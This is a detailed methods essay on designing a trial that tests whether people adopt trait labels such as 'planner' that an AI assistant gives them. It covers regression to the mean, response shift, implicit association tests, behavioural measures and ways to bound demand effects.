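Recent trials suggest that self-reported traits can change as much without an intervention as with one. *What Explains Personality Change Intervention Effects?* (Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 2,094 people in total. Participants in the three-month programmes moved closer to the personality they wanted, but in the second study a waitlist group changed about as much. The third study suggested that the programmes' advertising might have attracted people who were ready to change, or led participants to expect change.

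*Can personality be deliberately changed?* reports an even better comparison, from an eight-week online training in a character strength that each person had chosen, with 3,434 adults and both a placebo and a waitlist group. The placebo group's ratings of the targeted trait rose about as much as the training group's, and both rose more than the waitlist group's. The training did better than the placebo only on momentary states, not on lasting traits. People who knew the participants saw no difference between the groups in how much the trait had changed.

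In *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention*, a 2025 trial, conscientiousness didn't drift in the waitlist group and rose by 0.93 standard deviations in the coached group. But only 44 people reached the 12-week follow-up, so that estimate is far less certain than the results of the two larger projects.

Comparing the two labelled arms removes any drift they share. The researchers should also advertise the planner trial as a test of an assistant for everyday tasks, without mentioning personality.

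Regression toward the mean is another kind of change that needs no cause. People with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average next time, because some of them were extreme partly by chance. With the figures from Soto and John's student sample, where organization averaged 3.57, the expected second score is

3.57 + 0.76 × (first score − 3.57).

Suppose researchers pick people who score 2.0 and tell them they are well organized. Eight weeks later, these people should average about 2.4 even if they ignored the label. That rise is about as large, in standard deviations, as the one Olaru and colleagues found after three months of coaching. People who scored 4.5 should fall to about 4.3, which could look like resistance to a true label.

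Random assignment deals with most of this. If the researchers take everyone who scored 2.0 and randomly call half of them planners and half improvisers, both halves will regress equally. If the researchers also want to describe how much one group changed, they can select people on the first baseline and measure change from the second, so that most of the movement toward the average happens before anyone hears a label.

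The same problem arises with assistants in ordinary use, because they too may base labels on unusual moments. A woman who is moving house will ask for a lot of checklists. If her assistant calls her a planner in March and by May she has gone back to wandering around cities without a plan, she may seem to have rejected the label, even though she changed only because the move was over.

### A label that changes the meaning of the questions

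A response shift happens when people's answers change because they understand the questions differently. A participant who is told she is a planner may start comparing herself with people who book trips a year ahead. She would then give herself a lower score for the same habits, and the trial would underestimate the label's effect. The trial could also overestimate the effect if the label led her to count writing a shopping list as planning.

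Researchers can look for response shifts with a model of how people answer each item:

answer to item *j* = *τⱼ* + *λⱼ* × trait + noise.

Here *λⱼ* is how strongly item *j* reflects the trait, and *τⱼ* is how readily people agree with it whatever their level of the trait. If the trait rises by Δ and people read the items as before, the average answer to each item should rise by *λⱼ*Δ. If one item rises much more than that while the others don't change, a change in the trait alone can't explain it, and that item's *τⱼ* must have changed.

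Olaru and colleagues tested this by holding each *τⱼ* constant over time and checking how much worse the model fitted. In their simulations, the test detected 73% of real violations and gave a false positive in 3% of cases. In the PEACH data, it flagged the assertiveness facet, where only one item had moved, and conscientiousness as a whole, where responsibility had lagged behind the other two facets. In the planner trial, the researchers can run the same test between arms at week 12.

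The test can't distinguish a new understanding of an item from a real but narrow change, such as when a person starts planning her trips and nothing else. It also misses a shift that affects every item in proportion, because that looks exactly like a change in the trait.

The trial can detect a general shift in standards by asking people to judge somebody else. At week 12, after rating themselves, participants in every arm read that Sam books his trains a month ahead but packs on the morning he leaves, and they rate him on the same planning items. If participants in the planner arm rate him 0.3 points lower than those in the improviser arm do, the label has probably made people stricter, and the self-ratings understate its effect. This assumes that people hold Sam to the same standard as themselves, which is plausible but not certain.

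### Questions that change people

Asking people about their behaviour can change it. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, reviewed experiments in which researchers asked people to predict whether they would do something, then checked whether they did. People tend to predict that they will do the respectable thing, and the prediction makes them more likely to do it, which the paper calls the self-prophecy effect. In the 1984 US presidential election, for example, 87% of the students who had predicted whether they would vote did vote, compared with 62% of those who hadn't made a prediction.

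That experiment had only 56 participants. Another, with 1,139, found no effect in an election where turnout was already about 87%. Across all 11 studies in the review, the average correlation between making a prediction and acting accordingly was a fairly small .13. The effect can last, though. Lapsed health club members who predicted whether they would go to the club averaged 10.25 visits over the next six months, while the others averaged 5.1. With 95 people, that difference was only just significant.

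The effect appeared mostly for socially desirable actions, and when people couldn't confidently predict their behaviour from experience. In one primary election, it was significant only among people who had voted some of the time. Sprott, Spangenberg and Fisher, in *The Importance of Normative Beliefs to the Self-Prophecy Effect*, also found that predicting an action influences behaviour most when people believe strongly that they ought to do it. Planning ahead is fairly socially desirable, and most participants in the planner trial have mixed evidence about whether they do it, so questions about it might influence them. Rating a trait is less pointed than predicting an action. The daily reports are a bigger worry, because someone who has to say every evening whether she decided on dinner before noon may start deciding earlier.

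If the questions raise planning equally in every arm, they don't affect the comparison between labels. They become a problem if they strengthen the label's effect. For example, a participant might ignore "you're a planner" until a questionnaire makes her think about how much she plans.

The Solomon four-group design tests for this. Researchers randomize who gets the treatment and, separately, who answers questions beforehand, and then measure everyone at the end. In the planner trial, skipping only the baseline questions wouldn't be enough, because the questions at weeks 2, 4 and 8 could have the same influence. So a randomly chosen quarter of each arm should answer no questions about planning until week 12. On the earlier dates, they can fill in questionnaires of the same length about sleep or the news, so that they hear from the researchers as often as the other participants do. The average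 planning scores at week 12 might then look like this.

| | Planner arm | Improviser arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered planning questions throughout | 3.45 | 3.15 | 0.30 |
| Answered them only at week 12 | 3.30 | 3.10 | 0.20 |

In this invented result, the repeated questions raised ratings in both arms and increased the label's effect by 0.10 points. The smaller effect of 0.20 would be the better estimate for ordinary life, where people don't fill in personality questionnaires between chats.

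The estimate of that extra 0.10 would be imprecise. Even if half the participants skipped the early questions, its standard error would be twice that of the overall difference between the labels, so detecting an effect of the same size would take four times as many people. The trial can rule out a large influence of the questions but probably not a small one. The researchers also won't know how people who skipped the early questions saw themselves at the start, so they can't use this group to compare true labels with false ones.

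## Measures that do not ask people to rate themselves

A participant filling in a questionnaire may not have noticed that her view of herself has changed, or she may pick whichever answer sounds better. Psychologists have tried to get around this by timing people's responses, testing their memory, observing their behaviour and asking their friends. The timed tests are the best known, but for the planner trial they will probably be less informative than observations of behaviour and reports from friends.

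### Sorting words against the clock

In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), people sort words as fast as they can with two keys. Greenwald and Farnham (2000), in *Using the Implicit Association Test to Measure Self-Esteem and Self-Concept*, used it to measure how strongly people link themselves with good or bad things. A version for the planner trial would use words about planning and improvising instead.

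Words appear on a screen one at a time. Some refer to the participant ("I", "mine") and some to other people ("they", "theirs"). The rest describe planning ("prepared", "methodical") or improvising ("spontaneous", "adaptable"). The participant presses a key to show which category each word belongs to, and the categories change sides partway through.

| Block | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|
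| 1 (practice) | Me | Not me |
| 2 (practice) | Planner | Improviser |
| 3 and 4 | Me, Planner | Not me, Improviser |
| 5 (practice) | Not me | Me |
| 6 and 7 | Not me, Planner | Me, Improviser |

Someone who thinks of herself as a planner should find blocks 3 and 4 easier, because the words on the left key all seem to be about her. In blocks 6 and 7 she has to put "mine" with "spontaneous", which should slow her down slightly. The score, called D, expresses the difference relative to how much her response times vary:

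D = (mean time with "me" and "improviser" together − mean time with "me" and "planner" together) ÷ standard deviation of all the trials in both pairings.

If she averages 760 milliseconds when "me" shares a key with "improviser" and 700 when it shares one with "planner", and the standard deviation is 200, then D = (760 − 700) ÷ 200 = 0.30. A positive score means she links herself more with planning than with improvising. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003) developed this scoring method in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, partly because slow responders tended to get larger differences in milliseconds. Taking twice as long on every response doubles both the difference and the standard deviation, so D stays the same.

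D doesn't measure how strongly a participant links herself with either trait alone. A score of 0.30 could come from someone who sees herself as an excellent planner and a decent improviser, or from someone who sees herself as a fair planner and a terrible improviser. Psychologists have disputed whether a score of zero means that a person leans neither way, but this matters little here because the trial compares average scores between arms.

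Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, recommend piloting the word lists until people can sort each word in roughly 600 to 800 milliseconds with an error rate below 10%. They advise against negations such as "unplanned", since a reader has to understand "planned" first. Half the participants should start with "me" and "improviser" together, because whichever pairing comes first tends to look stronger.

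The two lists should also be equally flattering. In *Development and initial validation of an implicit measure of humility*, Rowatt, Powers and colleagues (2006) gave 135 students a test that contrasted humility with arrogance. Most people would rather be humble than arrogant, so a student could score as humble just by linking herself with the nicer words. Perkins (2006) raises this as a general problem with measuring how people see themselves. "Planner" and "improviser" are a better pair because both are mild compliments.

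### Timing "me" and "not me"

An older method is simpler and closer to the question of adoption. Markus (1977), in *Self-Schemata and Processing Information About the Self*, showed 48 female students a series of adjectives and had them press a "me" or "not me" button for each. The students didn't know she was timing them. She had used an earlier questionnaire to choose 16 who saw themselves as independent, 16 as dependent, and 16 who placed themselves in the middle and didn't consider the matter important.

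Most students in all three groups said "me" to "independent", "ambitious" and "individualistic", but the dependent group took longer to do so. The independent group claimed almost as many dependent adjectives as independent ones, but claimed the independent ones faster. The middle group was equally quick with both kinds. Markus concluded that some people endorse a trait because they already think of themselves that way, while others do so because it sounds good or they have no reason to object. Both would give the same answer on a questionnaire, but the difference between them is close to the difference between adopting a label and accepting it.

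Three weeks later, Markus gave 47 of these students a fake test of suggestibility, with electrodes on their fingers. She told those who saw themselves as independent that they were highly suggestible, and those who saw themselves as dependent that they weren't suggestible at all. The middle group received one of the two results at random. She kept the adjectives from the button task out of the feedback.

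When students then rated their own suggestibility on an 11-point scale, the middle group placed themselves 2.83 points from the midpoint in the direction of the feedback, and the others 2.17. That difference was significant only on a one-tailed test. None of the groups changed how many independent or dependent adjectives they said described them. Students with a definite self-view became slower to judge those adjectives, although they generally became faster on unrelated ones. Markus thought they were checking the surprising result against what they already believed. The middle group didn't slow down, perhaps because they saw no connection between being suggestible and traits such as conforming.

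In this experiment, one of the closest precedents for the planner trial, students accepted the feedback without adopting it. The experiment also shows that response times can be hard to interpret. A habitual improviser who is told she is a planner may take longer to respond to "methodical" because she is resisting the label, or because she has started to reconsider how she sees herself. The students with firm self-views all received feedback that contradicted them, so Markus couldn't compare them with similar students who received none. In the planner trial, the opposite labels and the no-label arm would provide that comparison, and adjectives about trust could serve as the unrelated words.

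### Remembering words about oneself

People tend to remember words better after considering whether the words describe them. In Rogers, Kuiper and Kirker's *Self-reference and the encoding of personal information* (1977), 59 undergraduates judged adjectives in four ways, including how a word sounded, what it meant and whether it described them. In a surprise test afterwards, they were best at recalling the words they had considered as descriptions of themselves.

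At week 12, participants in the planner trial could judge 40 adjectives, ten of them about planning, and then write down as many as they remembered. Someone who had come to see herself as a planner might recall more of the planning words because she would have more memories to connect them with. The test could reveal a self-view she hadn't thought to mention.

However, it isn't clear that adoption would improve recall. A student thesis, *Self-Schematicity and the Self-Reference Effect*, looked for this memory advantage with words about extraversion and found it only in people who did not have a definite view of themselves on that trait. This is weak evidence, but it points in the opposite direction. People can also remember a word that doesn't describe them. In *The self-specificity of the incidental self-reference effect*, Kim and Philipps (2026) found that people recognized words best when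 the words had merely appeared with a reference to themselves, less well when they had appeared with a reference to somebody close to them, and worst when they had appeared with a reference to a stranger. An assistant that says "you're a planner" a dozen times creates that kind of pairing whether or not the user believes it. The test also works as a surprise only once, so if the researchers use it at all, they should save it for week 12.

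### How far to trust the timed tests

The IAT sometimes predicts things that questionnaires don't. In *Assessing individual differences in achievement motivation with the Implicit Association Test*, 88 students took an IAT about achievement and also rated themselves. The two measures were uncorrelated. Among students who received feedback during a concentration test, the IAT predicted how well they did, while the self-ratings didn't. If this holds for planning, an IAT might detect a change that participants can't report.

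IAT scores aren't very stable, though. Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, pooled 58 estimates of the correlation between people's IAT scores on two occasions, and the average was .50. For comparison, Soto and John's four organization questions reached .76 over eight weeks. The IAT is more consistent within a single sitting, averaging .80. Part of each score therefore reflects something real but temporary about the person. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) describe the same pattern as common among implicit measures.

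A retest correlation of .50 is good enough for comparing the averages of two arms, as Greenwald and colleagues point out in their guide, but not for deciding whether a particular person has changed. It also means that the trial would need more participants. Repeating the test and averaging the results raises the correlation. By the standard formula, the average of two tests on different days should have a retest correlation of about .67, and Greenwald and colleagues report .89 for the average of eight tests over two years.

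It is harder to say what the scores mean. Greenwald and Lai define "implicit" in the test's name as "indirectly measured", which leaves open whether the self-views it picks up are unconscious. The test may measure whichever associations are active at the time. Jost (2019), in *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT*, defends the test partly on these grounds. He argues that modest retest correlations don't discredit it, because associations can change and people express them differently in different contexts. This is a reasonable defence of the test in general, but it creates a problem for a study of adoption. If context affects the scores, an assistant that calls someone a planner could shift that person's score for a day or two without changing what they believe about themselves.

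Other psychologists doubt that the test measures self-views at all. Bosson, Swann and Pennebaker (2000), in *Stalking the Perfect Measure of Implicit Self-Esteem*, compared seven implicit measures of self-esteem and found that they didn't correlate with one another and correlated only weakly with questionnaires. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, argues that researchers haven't shown that the IAT measures what it is supposed to. On his blog, Replication Index, he points out that people's scores on self-esteem IATs don't agree with ratings by those who know them.

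The planner trial can test this directly. At week 0, before anyone has heard a label, the researchers can check whether people with higher planning scores on the IAT also rate themselves as better planners, and whether their friends rate them that way too. If the IAT scores correlate with neither rating, a difference in those scores between the arms at week 12 would be very hard to interpret.

The most serious evidence against relying on the IAT comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019), which combined 492 experiments with 87,418 participants. The experimenters could shift implicit scores, but self-reports changed less and behaviour hardly changed. Changes in implicit scores also didn't explain the changes that did occur in self-reports or behaviour. Many of the experiments were about prejudice, but Lai (2018) notes in *Experimentally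 Induced Changes in Implicit Measures Do Not Influence Behavior. Why?* that they also covered self-esteem, personality and moral identity.

Procedures that repeatedly associated two concepts were among the most effective at shifting scores. Telling someone "you're a planner" for eight weeks is such a procedure, so the trial could well find an effect on the IAT alone. Forscher and colleagues' evidence is limited because most of the interventions were brief and most of the participants were students, as Neuroscience News' *Change the bias, change the behavior?* reports. Eight weeks of labelling might have effects beyond the IAT, but the researchers would need another measure to show them.

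Participants can also fake the test, although it is harder to fake than a questionnaire. In experiments, people who were told how it works have altered their scores. A participant who wants to look like a planner only has to slow down when "me" shares a key with "improviser". In the example above, an extra 100 milliseconds on each of those trials would raise D from 0.30 to about 0.75. Few participants will bother, but those who have read about the test online will know how to do it.

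### Separating a label from a familiar word

Hearing "planner" twelve times makes the word more familiar, and people sort familiar words faster. This may distort scores more for "improviser", which most people rarely hear. Greenwald and colleagues warn that the IAT can make an unfamiliar category look weakly associated with everything else. After eight weeks, participants in the improviser arm would know the word well, so their scores might shift even if they had not adopted the label.

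One precaution is to follow Markus and keep the assistant's words out of the test. The headings on the screen could be "Decides early" and "Decides late" instead of "Planner" and "Improviser". Another is to test participants at week 12, a month after the last label, as well as at week 8.

The researchers can also add two arms in which people read the word without being labelled. In one, the assistant sometimes offers "a weekend planner for you". In the other, it offers "an improviser's guide to leftovers for you". Both phrases pair the word with "you", which matters because Kim and Philipps found that such pairings affect memory, but neither describes the user. People in these arms should read the words as often as people in the labelled arms do. Suppose the average differences in D were as follows.

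| Difference in D between the "planner" and "improviser" versions | Week 8 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant labels the user | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| The assistant only uses the word | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| What the label adds | 0.08 | 0.11 |

In this invented result, more than half of the apparent effect at week 8 came from the word, and nearly all of that part had faded by week 12. The label contributed the remaining 0.11. Without the word-only arms, the researchers might have reported that the label's effect had shrunk by almost half.

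If the budget can't cover these arms, dropping the timed tests would be better than running them without this comparison. Participants should take the timed tests after the questionnaires, so that sorting words about planning doesn't influence their self-ratings. The people who skip the early questions about planning should also skip the early IATs.

### What people do when it costs them something

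Behaviour is easier to interpret if people have to give something up to plan. At week 12, the researchers could thank participants with a choice of two restaurant vouchers. The open voucher is worth £40 on any evening in the next two months. The fixed voucher requires participants to name a date and time now, which they can't change later. Participants make this choice several times, with the fixed voucher worth £40, £42, £44 and so on. The software then picks one of these choices at random and sends them the voucher they chose, so they have a reason to take each choice seriously.

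The outcome is the smallest bonus for which a participant will commit to a date. If the average is £4 among people called planners and £6 among people called improvisers, those called planners were more willing to settle their arrangements early. Participants choose on the survey website, so the assistant can't choose for them.

This task's main strength is that participants give something up by acting like planners. But it records only one decision, and a nurse with unpredictable shifts might want the open voucher even if she likes to plan. Random assignment should spread such people evenly across the arms, but they still add noise. A careful planner might also take the open voucher and book a table that afternoon, so the task measures willingness to commit early, which is only part of planning.

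Calendar records cover more of ordinary life. With permission, a program could read when each entry was created and when the event took place, without collecting titles or names. If someone enters a Saturday dinner on the Monday before, the lead time is five days. Researchers could compare median lead times across the arms, along with the share of events that people moved or cancelled on the day. Most calendars go back years, so researchers could also see what people did before they heard of the study and had a reason to change their behaviour.

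Many people don't keep a calendar, and those who do are probably better planners than average. Colleagues create many of the entries, so the program should exclude those, along with any the assistant added. It should count only entries created after week 8, when the tailored schedules stop. Even then, a longer gap between creating an entry and the event might mean only that someone had started writing plans down earlier. Task lists have the same weakness, since people can list tasks without doing them.

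A difference in either measure wouldn't show that people see themselves differently. Markus discusses an experiment by Valins and Ray, who gave people with a fear of snakes false feedback about how frightened they were. Those people then went closer to a snake than a comparison group did, but didn't describe themselves as less afraid.

### What friends notice

At the start of the trial, each participant can nominate a friend, relative or partner who sees her at least once a week. At weeks 0 and 12, that person rates her on a few items about trust and on the same four planning items, reworded in the third person (for example, "she works out the details of a trip before leaving"). The researchers tell these raters only that the study is about an assistant for everyday tasks, not which arm the participant is in.

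Friends judge her by their own standards, so a label that changed what she means by "details" wouldn't automatically change their ratings. They have also seen her in many situations where no researcher was watching. But they can't see what she believes about herself, and they may not notice a change until it has lasted a while. Even in the PEACH coaching trial, friends and relatives reported less change than participants did, so friends could easily miss the weaker effect expected from a label.

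Friends who rate a participant may also find out about the label. If she mentions that her assistant keeps calling her a planner, a friend might start to see her that way. After the final ratings, the researchers should ask friends whether the participant has told them anything the assistant said about her. They shouldn't simply drop the friends who say yes, because people who talk about the label may be the ones it affected most. Instead, they can report the results both with and without those friends.

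### Which results would count as adoption

Adoption is a change in self-concept, so a finding of adoption in the planner trial should require a difference between the two labelled arms at week 12 in either self-ratings or unprompted self-descriptions. The other measures help show whether that difference reflects a real change.

| Self-ratings or self-descriptions | Behaviour or friends' ratings | Timed tests, after subtracting the effect of the word | Conclusion |
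|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | Differ | Differ or not | Strong evidence of adoption |
| Differ | Don't differ | Differ | Some evidence of adoption, perhaps without any effect on behaviour |
| Differ | Don't differ | Don't differ | Possibly adoption, but participants may have answered to please |
| Don't differ | Differ | Differ or not | A change in habits, not adoption |
| Don't differ | Don't differ | Differ | A stronger association, not adoption |

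The difference in speed in the last row could still be the first sign of a self-view that people can't yet put into words, but it would be weak evidence of one, because seven measures of implicit self-esteem don't agree with one another. Forscher and colleagues' results also give little reason to expect such a self-view to show up in behaviour. Researchers who see this pattern could follow the participants for another six months to find out whether their self-ratings change in the same direction.

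The researchers should also choose one behavioural measure in advance as the main test. The restaurant voucher is probably the best choice, because everyone can complete it. If the voucher, the calendars and the friends' ratings each had a 2.5% chance of favouring the label by luck, and were independent, there would be about a 7% chance that at least one of them would do so.

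## Separating real change from answers given to please

Suppose that at week 12, people the assistant called planners rate themselves 0.25 points higher on planning than people it called improvisers. The labels may have changed how people see themselves, or people may remember their label, suspect that someone hopes to see it in their answers, and answer to please them. Psychologists have worried about this second possibility for more than sixty years, and it is harder to rule out for trait labels than for most treatments.

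### Orne's good subjects

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, described how much people will do when an experimenter asks. Acquaintances who had agreed to do a favour were asked for five push-ups, and typically replied "Why?" Those who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically replied "Where?" In another test, people received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Others had to tear up each sheet as they finished it, and most still carried on for hours. They explained afterwards that it must have been an endurance test or something similar. These groups had only three or four people each, so they illustrate the idea more than they test it.

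Orne thought that participants want the study to succeed, so they try to work out what it is meant to show. He used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues they use, which include rumours, the recruitment advert and the procedure itself. For example, if people take the same test before and after a treatment, they can tell that somebody expects a change.

He and a colleague also tested how strongly such cues can affect people. Twenty people each spent four hours alone in a comfortable, well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. Half had signed release forms and been given a red "panic button", as in experiments on sensory deprivation. The other half had no button and were told they were the control group. On 13 of 14 measures, the people with the button showed more of the effects that psychologists had attributed to sensory deprivation, although nobody had been deprived. Six of the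 differences were significant at a lenient 10% level.

Orne also believed that people mostly go along with the cues without deciding to, so asking them whether they were honest won't tell researchers much. He suspected that cues work best when they convey the purpose without making it obvious. People who become fully aware of what the experimenter expects may bias their answers the other way to be fair.

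### Why opposite labels don't solve this

In most experiments, participants have to infer the expected answer, but in the planner trial, the assistant tells them "you're a planner" a dozen times before they fill out a questionnaire about how much they plan.

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, separate what a researcher observes into three parts. For the planner trial, it would look like this:

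observed difference = true difference + demand effect in planner arm − demand effect in improviser arm.

Comparing opposite labels cancels any effect that is equal in both groups, such as the effect of a compliment. Demand effects probably push the two groups' answers in opposite directions, so they wouldn't cancel. If people called planners shade their answers up by 0.1 and people called improvisers shade theirs down by 0.1, the trial will show a difference of 0.2 even if nobody's self-concept has changed. Measuring the untouched trait, trust, can't reveal this, because someone who wants to confirm that she is a planner has no reason to change her answers about trust.

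### The researcher and the assistant

A participant may agree with a trait label because she wants to help the researchers, or because she feels awkward about contradicting an assistant that has been pleasant to her for two months. She may also think the assistant will read her answers and give better advice if they match its notes.

The difference matters because the study creates only one of these motives. De Quidt and colleagues point out that an experimenter sometimes stands in for a real authority, such as an employer, and that the wish to please the employer may then be part of what the researcher wants to measure. Users of commercial assistants can also find it easier to go along with a label than to dispute it, which is a real effect of these products but not adoption of the label.

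The two motives can also lead people to adopt a label. On Bem's account, a woman who politely agrees in week 2 may later take her agreement as evidence about herself. This is another reason to give the week 12 answers the most weight.

The pilot could test whether participants adjust their answers to please the assistant. Before the questionnaire, the researchers could tell a random half of them that the assistant will see their answers, and then share the answers with it afterwards. If these people rate themselves closer to the label than the others do, some of them are adjusting their answers to please the assistant.

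### What each precaution removes

A cover story keeps participants from arriving with the hypothesis in mind. The planner trial's advert describes a test of an assistant for everyday tasks, which is true but incomplete. The advert can't hide the label, though, and some people will guess the hypothesis. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) gave participants a menu of six or seven possible hypotheses after each experiment. Without any hint, 33% chose the right one, compared with about 15% expected from random guessing. If Orne's suspicion is right, the cues could even work best on people who only partly see through the cover story.

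Running the questionnaires under another study's name does more to reduce answers given to please. A survey company could invite the same people to a study of everyday habits, with a different title, design and contact address. The researchers would link the two sets of records by a code and vary the survey dates by a few days so they don't match the trial's schedule. They would ask about the label only in the assistant study's exit survey, after the last habits questionnaire. Most participants would then have no reason to think the assistant or its makers would see their self-ratings. Some will still connect the two studies, especially if both begin in the same fortnight. The arrangement also conceals more from participants than a vague advert does, so an ethics committee may not allow it.

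Including questions about other traits makes the planning questions less conspicuous. Four planning questions among the 60 items of the BFI-2 look like part of a general personality test. But a participant whom the assistant has repeatedly called a planner may well still notice them.

Assessors who don't know which arm a participant is in can't hint at the right answer or read planning into an ambiguous "I am" sentence, but participants can still know which label they heard. Orne describes the same problem in drug trials, where a doctor may not know who has the placebo, but patients can tell because they lack the side effects that others on the ward have.

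By week 12, the participant has had time to forget the exact word and no longer talks to an assistant that keeps using it. The delay doesn't help with people who remember the label or want to be consistent with their earlier answers. Mummolo and Peterson mention a panel study that included the key question only in the last round, to avoid this kind of pressure. The quarter of each arm that answers no planning questions until week 12 serves the same purpose. The pressure may be weaker than it sounds. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* cites a 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, which found that measuring an outcome before the treatment made estimates more precise without biasing them. However, that study covered survey experiments rather than two months of conversation.

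Delay also weakens real effects, so a difference that disappears by week 12 could have been either politeness or a short-lived change in self-concept.

### Asking people what they guessed

At the end of the exit survey, the researchers should ask what participants thought the study was about. Orne warned of a "pact of ignorance" at this stage. Participants know they aren't supposed to have seen through the experiment, and the experimenter doesn't want to lose their data, so neither pursues the question. He recommended starting with a very general question, pressing people who say "I don't know" to guess, and asking about specific hypotheses only later. The interviewer shouldn't know how the person behaved in the experiment.

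For the planner trial, the questions might run like this:

1. What do you think this study was about?
2. If you had to guess what the researchers hoped to find, what would you say?
3. Did the assistant ever describe what you are like? What did it say?
4. Did you connect the assistant with any other survey you took?
5. When you answered questions about yourself, did you ever think about what the assistant had said?

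The answers can show how widespread suspicion was, but they can't identify whose ratings are false. In one of Orne's earlier studies, an effect appeared only among participants who could state the hypothesis. They may have produced the effect because they knew the hypothesis, or they may have worked it out by noticing their own behaviour. Similarly, a woman who really has started planning more might conclude that the study was about planning.

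Excluding participants who correctly guessed the study's purpose can bias the comparison, because the label itself affects who guesses. Suppose that the labels have no effect on self-ratings. In each arm, half the participants are habitual planners who rate themselves 4, and half are habitual improvisers who rate themselves 3, so both arms average 3.5. Suppose also that a label that doesn't fit makes people suspicious, and 40% of those who hear one guess the purpose. Excluding them removes improvisers from the arm labelled planners, which raises its average, and removes planners from the other arm, which lowers its average. The labels then appear to have worked.

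| | Average of everyone | Average without the people who guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Planner arm | 3.50 | 3.63 |
| Improviser arm | 3.50 | 3.38 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.25 |

The exclusion has created a difference of 0.25 points where none existed. It can also hide a real effect. If the label changes only the people who pay attention to it, and they are also the ones who guess, dropping them removes everyone it changed.

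Mummolo and Peterson avoided this problem by sorting people before the second experiment according to their guesses about the first. The treatment effect in the second experiment was 6 percentage points larger among those who had guessed the first hypothesis correctly, but this difference was not statistically significant. Even if demand caused all of it, the average effect would have risen only from about 18 points to 21. The planner trial could include a short, unrelated survey experiment before random assignment and ask people to guess its purpose. This would be a rough measure, because people who guessed one experiment's hypothesis were only slightly more likely to guess another's.

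### Bracketing the true effect

Instead of concealment, de Quidt and colleagues propose deliberately telling some people that the researchers expect a high answer and others that they expect a low one. If these signals are stronger than any hints already in the study, the honest answer should lie between the two results.

In their model, a participant chooses the answer *a* that maximizes

*v*(*a*) + *φ* × *a* × *b*.

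Here *v*(*a*) is how well the answer suits her apart from any wish to please, *φ* is how much she wants to please the researchers, and *b* is her belief about what they want, from −1 (certainly a low answer) to 1 (certainly a high one). She answers honestly if she doesn't want to please them (*φ* = 0) or has no idea what they want (*b* = 0).

Write P⁺ and P⁻ for the average ratings in the planner arm after the high and low signals, and I⁺ and I⁻ for the averages in the improviser arm. The true difference between the labels then lies in this range:

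P⁻ − I⁺ ≤ true difference ≤ P⁺ − I⁻.

The lower end is the result if demand works against the label in both arms, and the upper end is the result if demand favours the label in both.

This requires two assumptions. One is that people on average move toward what the researchers say they expect, and not away from it. The other is that the signal is strong enough to reverse any impression that participants already have. Suppose that *p* is how informative a participant finds the study's own hints, and *q* is how informative she finds the signal, both between 0 and 1. If the hints point to a high answer and the signal to a low one, her belief becomes

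*b* = (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4, *b* is about 0.26. She still thinks the researchers want a high answer, so even her answer after the "low" signal is too high. With *q* = 0.8, *b* is about −0.38, and her answers after the two signals fall on either side of her honest answer.

De Quidt and colleagues tried this in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, such as dividing a dollar with a stranger or investing in a risky project. The weak signal began "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" and ended with a direction, such as "invest more" or "invest less". This wording is honest because the researchers do expect people to respond to whichever signal they see. For the strong signal, the researchers told people that they would "do us a favor" by choosing a higher or lower number.

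| | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between high and low signals | 0.13 standard deviations | 0.6 standard deviations |
| Range across the 11 tasks | About 0 to 0.29 | 0.23 to 1.06 |
| Average gift from $1 after high and low signals | 38 and 32 cents | 43 and 25 cents |
| Range for the effect of pay on effort | 0.67 to 0.75 | 0.23 to 1.21 |

The last row comes from a task in which people pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes, some for a small bonus and some for none. Without any signal, the bonus raised effort by 0.69 standard deviations, which is more than even the strong signals could account for.

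In another experiment, people did a task once without a signal and then again with a strong one. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move and 5% moved in the opposite direction, which supports the first assumption. The signals had about as much effect in this design as in comparisons between different people, so researchers can add them at the end of a study without recruiting anyone else.

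In the planner trial, participants would first answer the planning items normally at week 12. At the end of that survey, they would answer the items again with a randomly chosen signal, such as "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will rate themselves higher on planning than they normally would." The ratings below are invented, but if ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the shifts are about as large as the average shifts de Quidt and colleagues found.

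| | No signal | Weak, higher | Weak, lower | Strong, higher | Strong, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner arm | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.34 | 3.62 | 3.15 |
| Improviser arm | 3.15 | 3.20 | 3.11 | 3.38 | 2.92 |

The ordinary estimate is 3.40 − 3.15 = 0.25. With the weak signals, the true difference lies between 3.34 − 3.20 = 0.14 and 3.44 − 3.11 = 0.33, so answers given to please don't explain the whole result. With the strong signals, it lies between 3.15 − 3.38 = −0.23 and 3.62 − 2.92 = 0.70, so the range includes zero. Both ranges ignore sampling error, which would widen them.

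Researchers can also compare people who received the same signal, since they should have more similar ideas about what the researchers want. Here that gives 0.24 for the weak higher signal and 0.23 for the weak lower one. But this comparison removes the bias completely only if the signals leave no doubt about what the researchers want, and weak signals leave some doubt.

The strong signals would probably be of little use in this trial. If they shift answers by 0.6 standard deviations in each arm, the label's effect would have to exceed about 0.6 before the range excluded zero, and an effect of even 0.4 would be surprising. The weak signals give a useful range but may violate the second assumption. De Quidt and colleagues argue that a plain statement of what the researchers expect is stronger than the hints in a typical study, but that may not hold here, because an assistant that has called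 someone a planner twelve times has given more than a typical hint.

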